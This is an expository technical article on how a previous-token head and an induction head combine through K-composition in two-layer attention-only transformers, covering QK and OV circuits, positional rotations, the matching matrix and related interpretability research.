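# How two attention heads form an induction circuit: K-composition in two-layer attention-only transformers

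## Two-layer attention-only transformers and the repeated-sequence task

An induction circuit is a mechanism in transformer language models that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains A B and later A again, the circuit raises the probability the model assigns to B as the next token. It consists of two attention heads in different layers, and the head in the later layer uses the output of the head in the earlier one. The circuit is among the best-studied objects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied models that the AI company Anthropic had trained for the purpose, which were small enough to analyze almost completely.

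### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. At every position it outputs one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The model keeps a vector for each position. The vector at position i starts as x_i = W_E t_i, where W_E is the embedding matrix and t_i is a column vector with a one in the row for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it is the only channel between layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U maps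 the vector at each position to logits.

Standard transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks). MLP layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. In the models considered here, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. An attention-only transformer leaves out the MLP layers. Such models predict text poorly and nobody deploys them, but they isolate the part of the architecture that moves information between positions.

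### Two matrices for each head

An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, each carrying information from source positions to a destination position. For destination i, a head computes a query W_Q x_i, and for every source j ≤ i it computes a key W_K x_j and a value W_V x_j. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. A softmax over the sources turns the scores into weights A_ij that add up to one, and the table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

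Queries and keys only ever meet in a dot product, and nothing nonlinear stands between W_V and W_O. Four matrices therefore reduce to two:

    score_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j          where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K
    output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j       where W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK scores how strongly a destination vector attends to a source vector. W_OV determines what the head writes when it attends to a given source. Extending both to the vocabulary gives the QK circuit, W_E^T W_QK W_E, and the OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E. Each has one row and one column per token, or about 2.5 billion entries. An entry in the QK circuit measures how much one token attends to another, and an entry in the OV circuit measures how much attending to one token raises the logit of another.

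The LessWrong post *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* describes a one-layer transformer with one head that learned to output the largest number in a short list. Its QK circuit, with position vectors added in, gave higher scores to larger numbers. Its OV circuit had a bright diagonal, meaning that each number raised its own logit most. Together, the two matrices contain the whole algorithm, which is to attend to the largest number and repeat it. Without the position vectors, the QK circuit looked like noise, which shows that token-by-token tables can omit something the head depends on.

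These formulas follow Elhage and colleagues in treating vectors as columns, with matrices multiplying from the left. Code usually multiplies from the right. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* warns that his library does this, so W_OV appears there as W_V W_O. Anyone checking a formula against such code has to transpose the matrices.

### The task, and why random tokens

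Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task exactly in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For each position i, the correct output is the token that came right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the token at i. If there is no earlier occurrence, the correct output is a special blank symbol.

In ordinary text this behaviour is hard to tell apart from memorised statistics. A model that predicts "Bond" after "James" may have met the pair often in training, or it may favour "Bond" over "Cameron", "Brown" and many other names because "James Bond" has already occurred in the document. To separate the two explanations, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help with such an input, and training text contains nothing like it, so a model that predicts the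 second and third copies well must be using the first. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later based their definition of an induction head on the same kind of input, and stressed that the rule holds whatever A and B are.

When A has occurred several times before, a trained head typically spreads its attention over the tokens that followed each occurrence, rather than picking only the token after the latest one, as in the formal task.

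### What a single layer can do

One-layer attention-only models learn from context in a limited way. Elhage and colleagues describe them as a bigram model (a table of which token tends to follow which) plus skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form "source ... destination, next token". For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the model raises the logit of "mind".

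The head stores this pattern in two pieces. The QK circuit relates the source and destination tokens, the OV circuit relates the source and next tokens, and no part of the head relates all three. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function f(a, b, c) as a product f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c). Because of this factoring, a head that supports both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also support the mistaken phrases "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". The words "in" and "at" can only change how much the head attends to "keep", and don't affect what it writes when it does.

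Suppose a sequence of random tokens repeats, and the current token is the second A. The correct prediction is B, the token that followed the first A. A first-layer head could attend to the first A, but the vector there contains no information about what followed. It could instead attend to B, but in the first layer the key at that position depends only on B and its position, not on the token before it. The head therefore cannot identify B as the token that followed A. In natural text it can guess by attending to tokens that often follow A, but random tokens have no such pattern.

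Some one-layer heads are partial exceptions. Tokenisers often store " Ralph", with its leading space, as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". These heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This resembles induction, but it works because the single source token " Ralph" determines both "R" and "alph".

Sanford and colleagues prove this limit using a communication problem. Alice holds k bits and Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after one message from Alice. She has to send at least k bits, since she does not know which one he needs. The proof interleaves her bits with Bob's markers, which are all zeros except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and ends the sequence with another question mark. Solving the induction task at the last position then means naming Bob's bit. In a one-layer transformer, the weight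 that the last position gives to each of Alice's bits does not depend on the marker beside it, so Alice can compute her share of each head's weighted average without Bob's markers and send it to him with its total weight. The length of this message is proportional to h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the bits of precision. If the transformer always answered correctly, this message would solve the problem, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. The bound holds even with only three symbols and with position encodings. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision of order log n, provided the vocabulary is no larger than n.

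The theorem describes how a one-layer model must grow with context length, and it does not rule out a one-layer solution at the scale of the 2021 models. Multiplying 12 heads, 768 dimensions and, say, 16 bits of precision gives about 147,000, far more than a context of 2,048 tokens. For models of that size, the evidence that one layer is not enough comes from the argument about keys and from observation. Olsson and colleagues scored the heads of many models throughout training, and induction heads never formed in the one-layer models.

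### Composition, and multiplying out the layers

A second layer would add little if its heads read nothing but the original embeddings; it would only supply more skip-trigrams. The gain comes from composition, where a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. Since a head reads the residual stream through three matrices, this can happen in three ways:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, so that information gathered at the destination affects where the later head attends.
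- In K-composition, it enters the keys, so that information gathered at a source affects whether later positions attend to that source.
- In V-composition, it enters the values, so that the later head passes on material which the earlier head had already moved.

To see what each kind contributes, Elhage and colleagues use what they call path expansion. A layer's effect is the identity (the residual stream carrying on unchanged) plus a sum over heads. Writing the model as a product of layers and multiplying out the brackets yields a sum in which every term is one complete route from tokens to logits. For one layer:

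    logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

The first term is the direct path, which depends only on the current token and so can express only bigram statistics. Each remaining term is a path through one head h.

With two layers of twelve heads, the product has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One is the direct path, 24 pass through a single head in either layer, and 144 pass through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. The two-head terms are V-composition. Each behaves like a head in its own right, with attention pattern A^h2 A^h1 and matrix W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1, and Elhage and colleagues call them virtual attention heads. In the two-layer model they examined, these heads contributed little to its predictions. Dong and colleagues had already derived the same algebraic structure in work on how expressive attention is.

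Q- and K-composition enter this sum through the attention weights A^h2, not as separate routes. The expansion is linear in the tokens only if the attention patterns are held fixed, and the second layer's patterns depend on the first layer's output. The scores behind those patterns can be expanded by the same method. Counting only the routes to the logits would miss most of what makes an induction head work.

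### The 2021 models and their simplifications

Elhage and colleagues studied models with zero, one and two attention layers and a context of 2,048 tokens. Most had 12 heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 dimensions, which makes the residual stream 768 wide. One had 32 heads of 128 dimensions. In the 12-head models, W_QK and W_OV are 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64, so each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream.

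Many transformers add a position vector to the embedding at the start, and the residual stream then carries it through the layers. These models instead add fixed sine and cosine waves to the inputs of W_Q and W_K at each layer, but not to the inputs of W_V, similar to *Shortformer* (2020). Position can thus influence where a head attends, but the head's output carries no explicit position.

Nanda's glossary describes another induction circuit, which works by Q-composition. The first head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position vector. The second head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This requires the first head's values to contain position information. In the 2021 models they contain none, which rules out this circuit and leaves K-composition as the natural route.

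Leaving out the MLP layers is by far the largest simplification, since it removes about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The other simplifications change only how the model is described. The formulas above omit biases, the constant vectors that many implementations add after a matrix multiplication, but one can fold these into the weights by giving every vector an extra entry that always equals one. The formulas also omit the constant by which standard attention divides its scores, which can be absorbed into W_QK.

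Before each read from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of these steps except the division are linear or constant and merge into the neighbouring matrices. The division multiplies the whole vector by one number. Later matrices preserve this scaling, so it changes the size of a path's output but not its direction. As a result, paths through different layers are no longer strictly comparable in size. Each source vector also has its own divisor, so a raw score x_i^T W_QK x_j is only an approximate guide to which source receives the most attention.

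### The circuit in outline

In the sequence A B ... A, a first-layer head, the previous-token head, attends from B to the position before it and writes into B's residual stream that the preceding token was A. A second-layer head, the induction head, forms its query at the later A. Through K-composition, the key at B contains the record of A and matches this query, so the induction head attends to B and raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads to their co-author Chris Olah, who analysed the small models with Nanda. In their exposition, they first used the weights to measure which first-layer heads feed which second-layer heads, and noticed that the output of one first-layer head strongly affected the keys of several second-layer heads. They then used text and random tokens to find out what those heads were doing.

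## The first head: attending one token back and recording what was there

In the previous-token head, W_QK has to direct attention one position back, and W_OV has to leave a record of the token found there.

### A shift by one position is a rotation

The token at a source does not reveal whether it stands directly before the destination, so a first-layer head that attends one back has to use position. In the 2021 models, the vector p_i for position i consists of pairs of cosine and sine waves, with one pair for each frequency ω_k:

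    p_i = (cos ω_1 i, sin ω_1 i, cos ω_2 i, sin ω_2 i, ...)

Each pair is a point on a circle, and moving one position forward rotates that point by the angle ω_k, whatever the starting position. A single matrix R that rotates each pair by its own ω_k therefore turns every position vector into the next one: R p_j = p_(j+1). Elhage and colleagues note this in a footnote and conclude that W_QK can select any relative offset by rotating the dimensions that contain the waves.

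With these vectors added to the inputs of W_Q and W_K, the attention score has four terms:

    score_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK x_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

Only the last term depends on position alone. Suppose that W_QK rotates the k-th pair by ω_k and multiplies it by a positive weight a_k. It then turns p_j into a weighted version of p_(j+1). Since the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, the last term becomes

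    p_i^T W_QK p_j = Σ_k a_k cos(ω_k (i − j − 1))

At j = i − 1 every cosine equals 1, so no other source can score higher. The sum depends only on the distance between i and j, so the same weights work at every position. Rotating by 2ω_k instead would make the head attend two tokens back.

### What limits the sharpness of the peak

The previous token's share of attention depends on how far the other scores fall below the peak. At m positions from the peak, the score is lower by Σ_k a_k (1 − cos ω_k m). The table gives 1 − cos ω m, the drop per unit of weight, for three frequencies in radians per token.

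| Distance m from the peak | ω = 1 | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.175 | 0.0018 |
| 44 | 0.0002 | 1.307 | 0.095 |

Only the fast wave separates the previous token from its immediate neighbours. But it has almost completed a turn 6 positions from its peak, and has completed seven turns almost exactly at 44 positions, so on its own it would make the head attend to tokens at those distances too. Slower waves rule those tokens out, so a good previous-token head needs a mixture of frequencies. Each frequency takes up two dimensions of the query and key, so a head with 64 dimensions can use at most 32 frequencies.

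The softmax also limits the head, because it never gives one source all of the attention. Giving a source more attention requires a larger gap in scores. With only the current token and the token two back as competitors, putting 0.9 of the attention on the previous token would take a gap of about 2.9. The frequency ω = 1 provides that gap when the weight a is about 6.3, whereas ω = 0.1 would need a to be about 580. Longer contexts add competitors, and holding 0.99 of the attention against 2,047 other positions with equal scores takes a gap of about 12.2.

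The three terms that involve x_i or x_j also disturb the peak by raising or lowering scores depending on which tokens are present. A trained head can therefore depart from the one-token-back rule at particular tokens, such as quotation marks, articles and full stops.

### Learned and rotary positions

Many models learn a separate vector for each position. That design doesn't tie the vector for position i to the one for i − 1, so the model has to learn the relation in training. Elhage and colleagues note that the rotation argument still applies if the learned vectors come to resemble sine waves.

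In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model with learned position embeddings, the attention patterns of first-layer heads depend largely on relative position. The post *positional kernels of attention heads* reports that these patterns shift with the destination token and vary only weakly with the query. Head 0.7 attends to nearby tokens, head 0.9's preference declines slowly with distance, and head 0.5 attends almost uniformly.

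Learned position vectors also permit a cruder solution. *Sparse attention 4* describes a toy model that could not learn the previous-token task without its two-dimensional position vectors. During training, the vector for the previous position moved to the opposite side of the origin from the vectors for the current position and the positions two and three back. The learned query-key matrix gave high scores to pairs of vectors on opposite sides, so the current position attended to the previous one. This works for the current position but not in general. The position two back would not attend to the one three back, because their vectors lie on the same side.

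Rotary encoding, which Llama 3 and Gemma use, builds the rotation into the attention calculation. The model adds no position vector. It splits each query and key into two-dimensional pieces and turns each piece by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the resulting score as the real part of a sum of rotating complex numbers. In terms of cosines, and without a constant factor, this is

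    score_ij = Σ_d |q_d| |k_d| cos(ω_d (i − j) + φ_d)

Here |q_d| and |k_d| are the lengths of the d-th pieces of the query and key, and φ_d is the angle from the key piece to the query piece before rotation. If φ_d = −ω_d for every piece, the formula becomes the same sum of cosines as before, which peaks at j = i − 1.

With added waves, the weights a_k are part of W_QK and are the same for every token. In the rotary formula, the weights and angles depend on the query and key, and therefore on the tokens, so a purely positional head needs queries and keys that hardly vary. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, construct such a head by making all keys identical and setting the query to the key turned back by one step. They prove that its attention weight on the previous token can be made as close to one as desired,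 for sequences up to any chosen maximum length. They also prove that a head without position encoding cannot do this, because when every token is the same, a first-layer head computes the same key everywhere and has to divide its attention equally.

Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, appears to have learned something close to this construction. Barbero and colleagues measured the average lengths of the query and key pieces for each frequency on ten Shakespeare quotations, which gives only an upper bound on that frequency's effect. Slow frequencies dominated overall, but two of the 16 first-layer heads stood out for their use of fast ones. Head 0.5 attended to the current token and head 0.8 to the previous token. Gemma also has a head that uses fast frequencies but depends on content as well as position. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the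 start-of-text token.

An intervention supports the link between frequency and function. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, designed tasks that require either purely positional or purely token-based attention, and could control a transformer's performance on them by choosing which frequencies its heads used.

### What the head writes

When the weight on position i − 1 is close to one, a single term dominates the head's output, namely W_OV W_E t_(i−1). The 2021 models keep position vectors out of the values, so this output depends only on the token. After the first layer, the residual stream at i is approximately

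    x_i ≈ W_E t_i + W_OV W_E t_(i−1) + output of the other first-layer heads

In the sequence A B ... A, the residual stream at B now contains the embedding of B and a transformed embedding of A. If the head spreads its attention over several tokens, it writes a mixture of their transformed embeddings, weighted by attention.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the head as writing the token embedding of source j into the stream at i if the position vector of j equals that of i − 1. This shorthand omits the transformation by W_OV, which the circuit needs.

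The first head has to record "the previous token was A" rather than just "A", because the second-layer head has to find positions whose previous token was A. If W_OV were the identity matrix, the stream at B would contain W_E A + W_E B, which is the same sum as for an A preceded by B. Keys that respond to A would then respond to the first A, to the B after it, and to the later A from which the second-layer head is searching.

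W_OV can keep information about the previous token separate from the current token's embedding by writing it in directions the original embeddings barely use. If the token embeddings have little component in the head's 64-dimensional output subspace, a later W_K that reads only from that subspace will pick up information about the previous token and very little about the current one.

The residual stream usually has room for this separation. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to embeddings and unembeddings. In models with a wide residual stream, both were concentrated in a fairly small share of the dimensions. Even a subspace chosen at random would give considerable separation, because a randomly oriented vector in 768 dimensions has on average only one twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional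 subspace. Complete separation for every head may not be possible, however, because twelve heads with 64 dimensions each can already fill all 768, before counting the embeddings.

The head's output at position i also goes directly to the unembedding, where it adds W_U W_OV W_E t_(i−1) to the logits. This can raise the logits of tokens that often come two places after t_(i−1), so a previous-token head can be useful even if no later head uses its output.

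### Fifty thousand tokens in 64 dimensions

The head compresses the previous token's identity into a value vector of 64 numbers before writing it. A 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular directions, so the records of different tokens must overlap, and a later head that tests for A will also respond somewhat to other tokens.

Random directions give a rough idea of how much the records overlap. In 64 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/8 in size, compared with about 1/28 in the full 768 dimensions. For any one token, the most similar of 50,000 random directions would have a cosine of nearly 0.5. A key that gives a score of 10 for the right token would then give nearly 5 for the most similar wrong token. This difference is enough to tell the two apart if the scores are large, but the margin is much smaller than it would be with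 orthogonal directions. Training can improve on random placement by keeping apart the tokens that matter most for prediction and letting rare or interchangeable ones lie close together.

Elhage and colleagues call the value vector a bottleneck because it is much smaller than the residual stream and is a head's only means of carrying information from one position to another. A model can carry more information by giving a second head the same attention pattern, which they report sometimes happens, but it then can't use that head for something else.

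### Previous-token heads in trained models

In the two-layer model Elhage and colleagues examined, the first-layer head that feeds the induction heads attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two back. A sum of cosines would produce this attention pattern, because the score falls by the same amount one step to either side of the peak.

The post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* separates the influence of position from that of the tokens in another two-layer attention-only model, available through the TransformerLens software library. It examines head 0.3 on sequences of random tokens:

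- With position vectors alone, the score peaked one back. The current token and the one two back scored about equally, and everything else was much lower. After the softmax, essentially all attention went to the previous token.
- With token embeddings alone, all attention went to the special token that marks the start of the text.
- With both, attention was divided mainly between the start token and the previous token, while the current token and the one two back received about 0.07 each.

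The token embeddings weakened the peak. Averaged over random tokens, their own scores were the same at every position except the first, and adding a constant to all scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so something must have shrunk the positional part. Layer normalisation is one possible cause. If the model adds position vectors before that step, a token embedding makes the whole vector longer, and the division then reduces the share due to position. The post does not test this.

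The same layer contains a head that attends mostly to the token two positions back. With position vectors alone, about 0.59 of its attention went to that token, 0.28 to the previous one and 0.10 to the one three back. With token embeddings included, it behaved more like a weighted average over the last five tokens. Elhage and colleagues write that they often see previous-token heads but not heads that attend two back, so models evidently differ. Their two-layer model had a head that attends to the last several tokens, and two of its induction heads also use that head's output.

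### Scoring previous-token heads

The usual score is the average attention each position gives to the one before it. In the attention pattern, these entries form the first subdiagonal, the line just below the main diagonal. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, define it for T context items followed by a query:

    previous-token score = (1/T) Σ_(t=2..T+1) A_(t,t−1)

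A score of 1 means that the head attends only to the previous position. The score of an untrained head depends on the length of the sequence. If it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier positions, its expected score is (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T)/T, which shrinks roughly as ln T / T. This is 0.34 for T = 8, a length Gonon and colleagues use in many of their experiments, and 0.004 for T = 2,048, so a score of 0.4 would be striking only at the longer length. They also report the highest score among all the heads in a model, reasoning that one specialised head is enough, and taking the maximum raises the baseline further.

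Raw attention weights can also understate what a head does. Many heads attend to a default position, often the start token, when nothing else matches, and the value vector there tends to be small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the source's value vector, which measures how large a vector the head moves from each position. This correction could matter for a head like 0.3 in the TransformerLens model, which divides its attention between the start token and the previous token.

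Neither measure shows that a later head uses the record. The attention score depends only on the query-key side of the head, so it would be the same if W_OV wrote nothing useful or if no later W_K read from the subspace W_OV writes to. Gonon and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to find an earlier vector that resembles the last one and output a transformed version of the vector that follows the earlier one. Previous-token scores rose in these models, but the models never solved the task because they had no second layer to read the record.

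The previous-token head is easy to overlook because the induction head's attention seems to explain the whole prediction. Elhage and colleagues warn that methods that trace a prediction back through gradients may encourage this mistake. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on B, its softmax is saturated, and small changes to the key at B have almost no effect. These methods then give little credit to the earlier A, whose identity the previous-token head wrote into that key.

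Head 0.3 also shows that a normal-looking attention pattern does not guarantee a working circuit. With position vectors alone, it could not attend from position 1 back to position 0, but the pattern looked normal once token embeddings were included. In the post's next test, the first A of a repeated pair was at position 0, where this model normally has its start token. The probability of B after the second A was 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with an average of 0.055 when the pair began at position 1. The fault could lie in the value vector that head 0.3 computes at position 0 or in the induction head's queries and keys, and head 0.3's attention pattern is not enough to tell which.

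## The second head's keys: finding where the current token occurred before

After the first layer, the residual stream at B contains a record of the A before it. The induction head has to turn that record into a high attention score when A occurs again. It computes the score with W_QK, which compares whole residual stream vectors, so the score mixes the useful comparison with many others. We can separate these comparisons by expanding the score into terms.

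### Four groups of terms

The second layer reads each token's embedding plus the output of every first-layer head:

    x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik W_OV^h W_E t_k

The query is computed from such a sum at the destination, and the key from one at the source. Substituting both sums into x_i^T W_QK x_j and expanding gives four groups of terms. In the table, g and h are first-layer heads, W_QK belongs to the second-layer head, and the counts assume twelve heads per layer.

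| Query side | Key side | Form of each term | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | direct | t_i^T W_E^T W_QK W_E t_j | 1 |
| through g | direct | Σ_k A^g_ik t_k^T W_E^T (W_OV^g)^T W_QK W_E t_j | 12 |
| direct | through h | Σ_l A^h_jl t_i^T W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E t_l | 12 |
| through g | through h | Σ_k Σ_l A^g_ik A^h_jl t_k^T W_E^T (W_OV^g)^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E t_l | 144 |

The direct term compares the current token with the source token, as a one-layer model does. With Q-composition, the head compares the source token with tokens that g moved to the destination. With K-composition, it compares the current token with tokens that h moved to the source. The last group compares tokens moved to the destination with tokens moved to the source.

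Elhage and colleagues write every term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W, where A_q and A_k are the attention patterns that moved information on the query and key sides, and W is the matrix that compares the results. If no information moved on one side, the identity matrix replaces that side's pattern. A minimal induction head needs only one of the 169 terms, with the identity on the query side and a previous-token pattern on the key side. Simplified models have fewer terms, and in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), twelve weights determine all the second-layer scores.

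Models that keep position vectors in the residual stream can instead use the Q-composition circuit described earlier, which relies on a query-side term.

### The matching matrix

Let h be the previous-token head. Its attention weight A^h_jl is close to one for l = j − 1 and close to zero elsewhere, so the sum over l reduces to a single term:

    t_i^T M t_(j−1)          where M = W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E

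W_QK comes from the induction head and W_OV from the previous-token head. From right to left, W_E embeds the token before the source, W_OV turns that embedding into the record, and W_QK scores the record against the embedding of the current token.

The matching matrix M has one row and one column per token. Entry (a, b) is the score added when the current token is a and the token just before the source is b. At the later A, the source B receives M(A, A), because A precedes it. Every other source receives M(A, x), where x is the token before that source. If the diagonal of M is large and the other entries are small, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier A.

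The entry M(A, A) does not depend on the source token B, so B can be any token, including one that never followed A in the training text. For the same reason, when A has occurred several times, the token after each occurrence receives the same M(A, A), and the head spreads its attention across these tokens unless other terms in the attention score separate them.

When the previous-token head spreads its attention, each source's score is a weighted average of entries from one row of M. Suppose the head puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token and 0.15 each on the current token and the one two back, and suppose M(A, A) is 10 and the rest of the row is zero. B then scores 7, while the earlier A and the token after B score 1.5 each. This gap of 5.5 gives B about 245 times the weight of either neighbour. A fixed share of attention on the start token, as in head 0.3 of the TransformerLens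 model, adds the same amount to every source's score, which doesn't affect the softmax. But the match is weaker because less attention goes to the previous token.

An induction head uses the record to decide where to attend, but a later head can instead copy the recorded token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer model that finds paths through small trees. The model receives the tree as a list of edges, and its first layer copies each edge's starting node into the position of the end node, much as a previous-token head would. Later heads, which the paper calls deduction heads, attend to the position whose own token matches the current one and copy the predecessor recorded there, so they map A B ... B to A.

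In code that multiplies by weight matrices on the right, M is W_E W_QK W_OV^T W_E^T, with W_QK = W_Q W_K^T and W_OV = W_V W_O. Omitting the transpose on W_OV gives a different matrix, which may not have a strong diagonal even if the circuit works.

### Two ways to build a diagonal

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write down weights that would match perfectly. They fix the embeddings at random values and merge the query and key matrices into one. With e_k for the embedding of token k and r_k = W_OV e_k for its record, the matrix is

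    W_QK = Σ_k e_k r_k^T

Each term pairs one token with its own record. If the embeddings are orthonormal and the records are too, then e_a^T W_QK r_b equals 1 for a = b and 0 otherwise, so M is the identity matrix. Multiplying W_QK by a constant greater than 1 makes the attention sharper.

The sum need not include every token. Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of characters in which each of certain trigger characters was always followed by the same character, chosen anew for each sequence. The induction head responded only to the triggers when they were the same in all sequences, but to every repeated character when the triggers varied. A matching matrix can therefore have large diagonal entries for some tokens and not others, depending on which matches improved prediction during training.

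Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, consider a different structure, in which the product W_QK W_OV is a multiple λ of the identity plus noise. M is then roughly λ W_E^T W_E, so its diagonal entries are roughly λ times the squared lengths of the embeddings, and its other entries are roughly λ times the dot products between different embeddings. Such a head would match any token with a usable embedding, even if training had never paired that token with its own record.

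Song and colleagues measure this structure by taking the mean of the diagonal of W_QK W_OV, subtracting the mean of all the matrix's entries, and dividing by the standard deviation of those entries. In a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, which they trained to copy repeated segments, this score rose abruptly at around 2,000 training steps, when the test errors fell. In GPT-2 and other pretrained models, pairs that combined one of the ten strongest previous-token heads with one of the ten strongest induction heads also had larger diagonals than random pairs.

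The 12-head models of 2021 have a residual stream of 768 dimensions, but the product has rank at most 64, so it can resemble a multiple of the identity only within a small subspace.

### Diagonal share, margin and near-duplicates

M is too large to read entry by entry. The simplest summary is the share of rows whose largest entry lies on the diagonal. Song and colleagues use a similar measure, the token matching ratio, which tests whether a token's highest score goes to its own record. Their model had a vocabulary of only 64 tokens, so chance alone would give about 1 in 64. With 50,000 tokens, it would give 1 in 50,000, so even a share of a few per cent would show a strong bias towards matching.

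Bietti and colleagues apply a related test to columns, holding the record fixed and checking which current token scores highest against it. Rows are better for predicting attention, because the softmax compares different sources for one current token.

A row whose diagonal entry leads by 0.1 adds as much to the share as one whose diagonal entry leads by 10, even though a lead of 0.1 raises the attention weight by only about 10 per cent. The margin between the diagonal entry and the runner-up measures the size of the lead, but it is a worst case because the runner-up may not occur in the context. The lead over ordinary tokens matters more in a long text. If 2,047 other sources have equal scores, a matching source needs a lead of 7.6 to receive half the attention and 9.8 to receive 90 per cent.

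The strict count is too harsh because vocabularies often contain near-duplicates, such as versions of a word with and without a capital or a leading space. If the row for " cat" has its largest entry in the column for " Cat", the strict count records a failure. This match would be an error on random tokens, but it is useful in ordinary text because both versions tend to have similar continuations. When testing OV matrices for copying, Elhage and colleagues also consider counting a token as a success if it is among the k highest, and the same adjustment works for M. However, this looser count can also record a success when an unrelated token has the largest entry.

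The eigenvalues of M offer a single number for the whole matrix, but they average over tokens and cannot reveal which rows fail.

### Comparing one row with another

Adding a constant to every entry in a row doesn't affect attention, because every source token's score changes by the same amount. A score of 5 may therefore be unusually high in the row for " cat" and ordinary in the row for " the". Elhage and colleagues warn that QK weights are not comparable between queries, and see no clearly right way to normalise them. Subtracting each row's mean removes the constant, but the result depends on whether the mean weights rare and common tokens equally.

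Taking the difference between two entries in the same row avoids the problem, because any amount common to both cancels. *Copy Suppression* (2023) does this for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which attends to one of two names in a sentence. The paper expands the difference between the two names' scores by splitting the query and the key into the contributions of earlier components. This shows which components make the head favour one name.

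The column test used by Bietti and colleagues is more easily distorted, because a large constant added to a current token's row could give that token the highest score in every column without changing the attention pattern. Random embeddings of equal length make this unlikely in their model, but trained embeddings might not. A constant added to a column does change attention. If the scores in column b are high for every current token, the head tends to attend to whatever follows b, whether or not the current token is b.

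### What the matrix leaves out

M is one term of the score, and the others can strengthen or override it. The direct term can raise or lower attention to particular source tokens, including earlier copies of the current one. This term is small on the key side if W_QK reads only from the subspace the previous-token head writes to, but this is not guaranteed.

Terms in which both the query and the key pass through first-layer heads allow longer matches. In Z A B ... Z A, a previous-token head writes Z into the vector at the later A, and a head that attends two positions back can write the earlier Z into the vector at B. Comparing these two records raises B's score when the last two tokens both match, which helps when A alone is too common to identify the right place. Using the previous-token head for both the query and the key would favour the earlier A instead of B, since Z directly precedes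 both copies of A. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, and presume that it serves this purpose.

Position adds more terms to the attention score, because the 2021 models also add their sine and cosine waves to the inputs of W_Q and W_K in the second layer. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each vector into a positional part and a contextual part, which gives four components of the attention score. In induction heads, the component that compares context with context was responsible for attention to identical tokens and to the tokens after them. This is evidence that the heads match tokens rather than rely on a memorised distance. It does not separate out the previous-token head's contribution, because the contextual part includes everything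 earlier layers added about the tokens.

With rotary encoding, the effective W_QK changes with the distance between source and destination, so the matching matrix M is different for every distance. Song and colleagues computed their main results at distance zero, then repeated the measurements at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and found no significant differences.

Layer normalisation can change which source gets the highest attention score, because each source vector has its own divisor. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) writes out these divisors for first-layer scores. If two sources have raw scores of 10 and 9 and divisors of 1.2 and 1.0, their final scores are 8.3 and 9, so the second source now scores higher. The destination's divisor is the same for all sources, so it makes attention sharper or flatter without changing their order.

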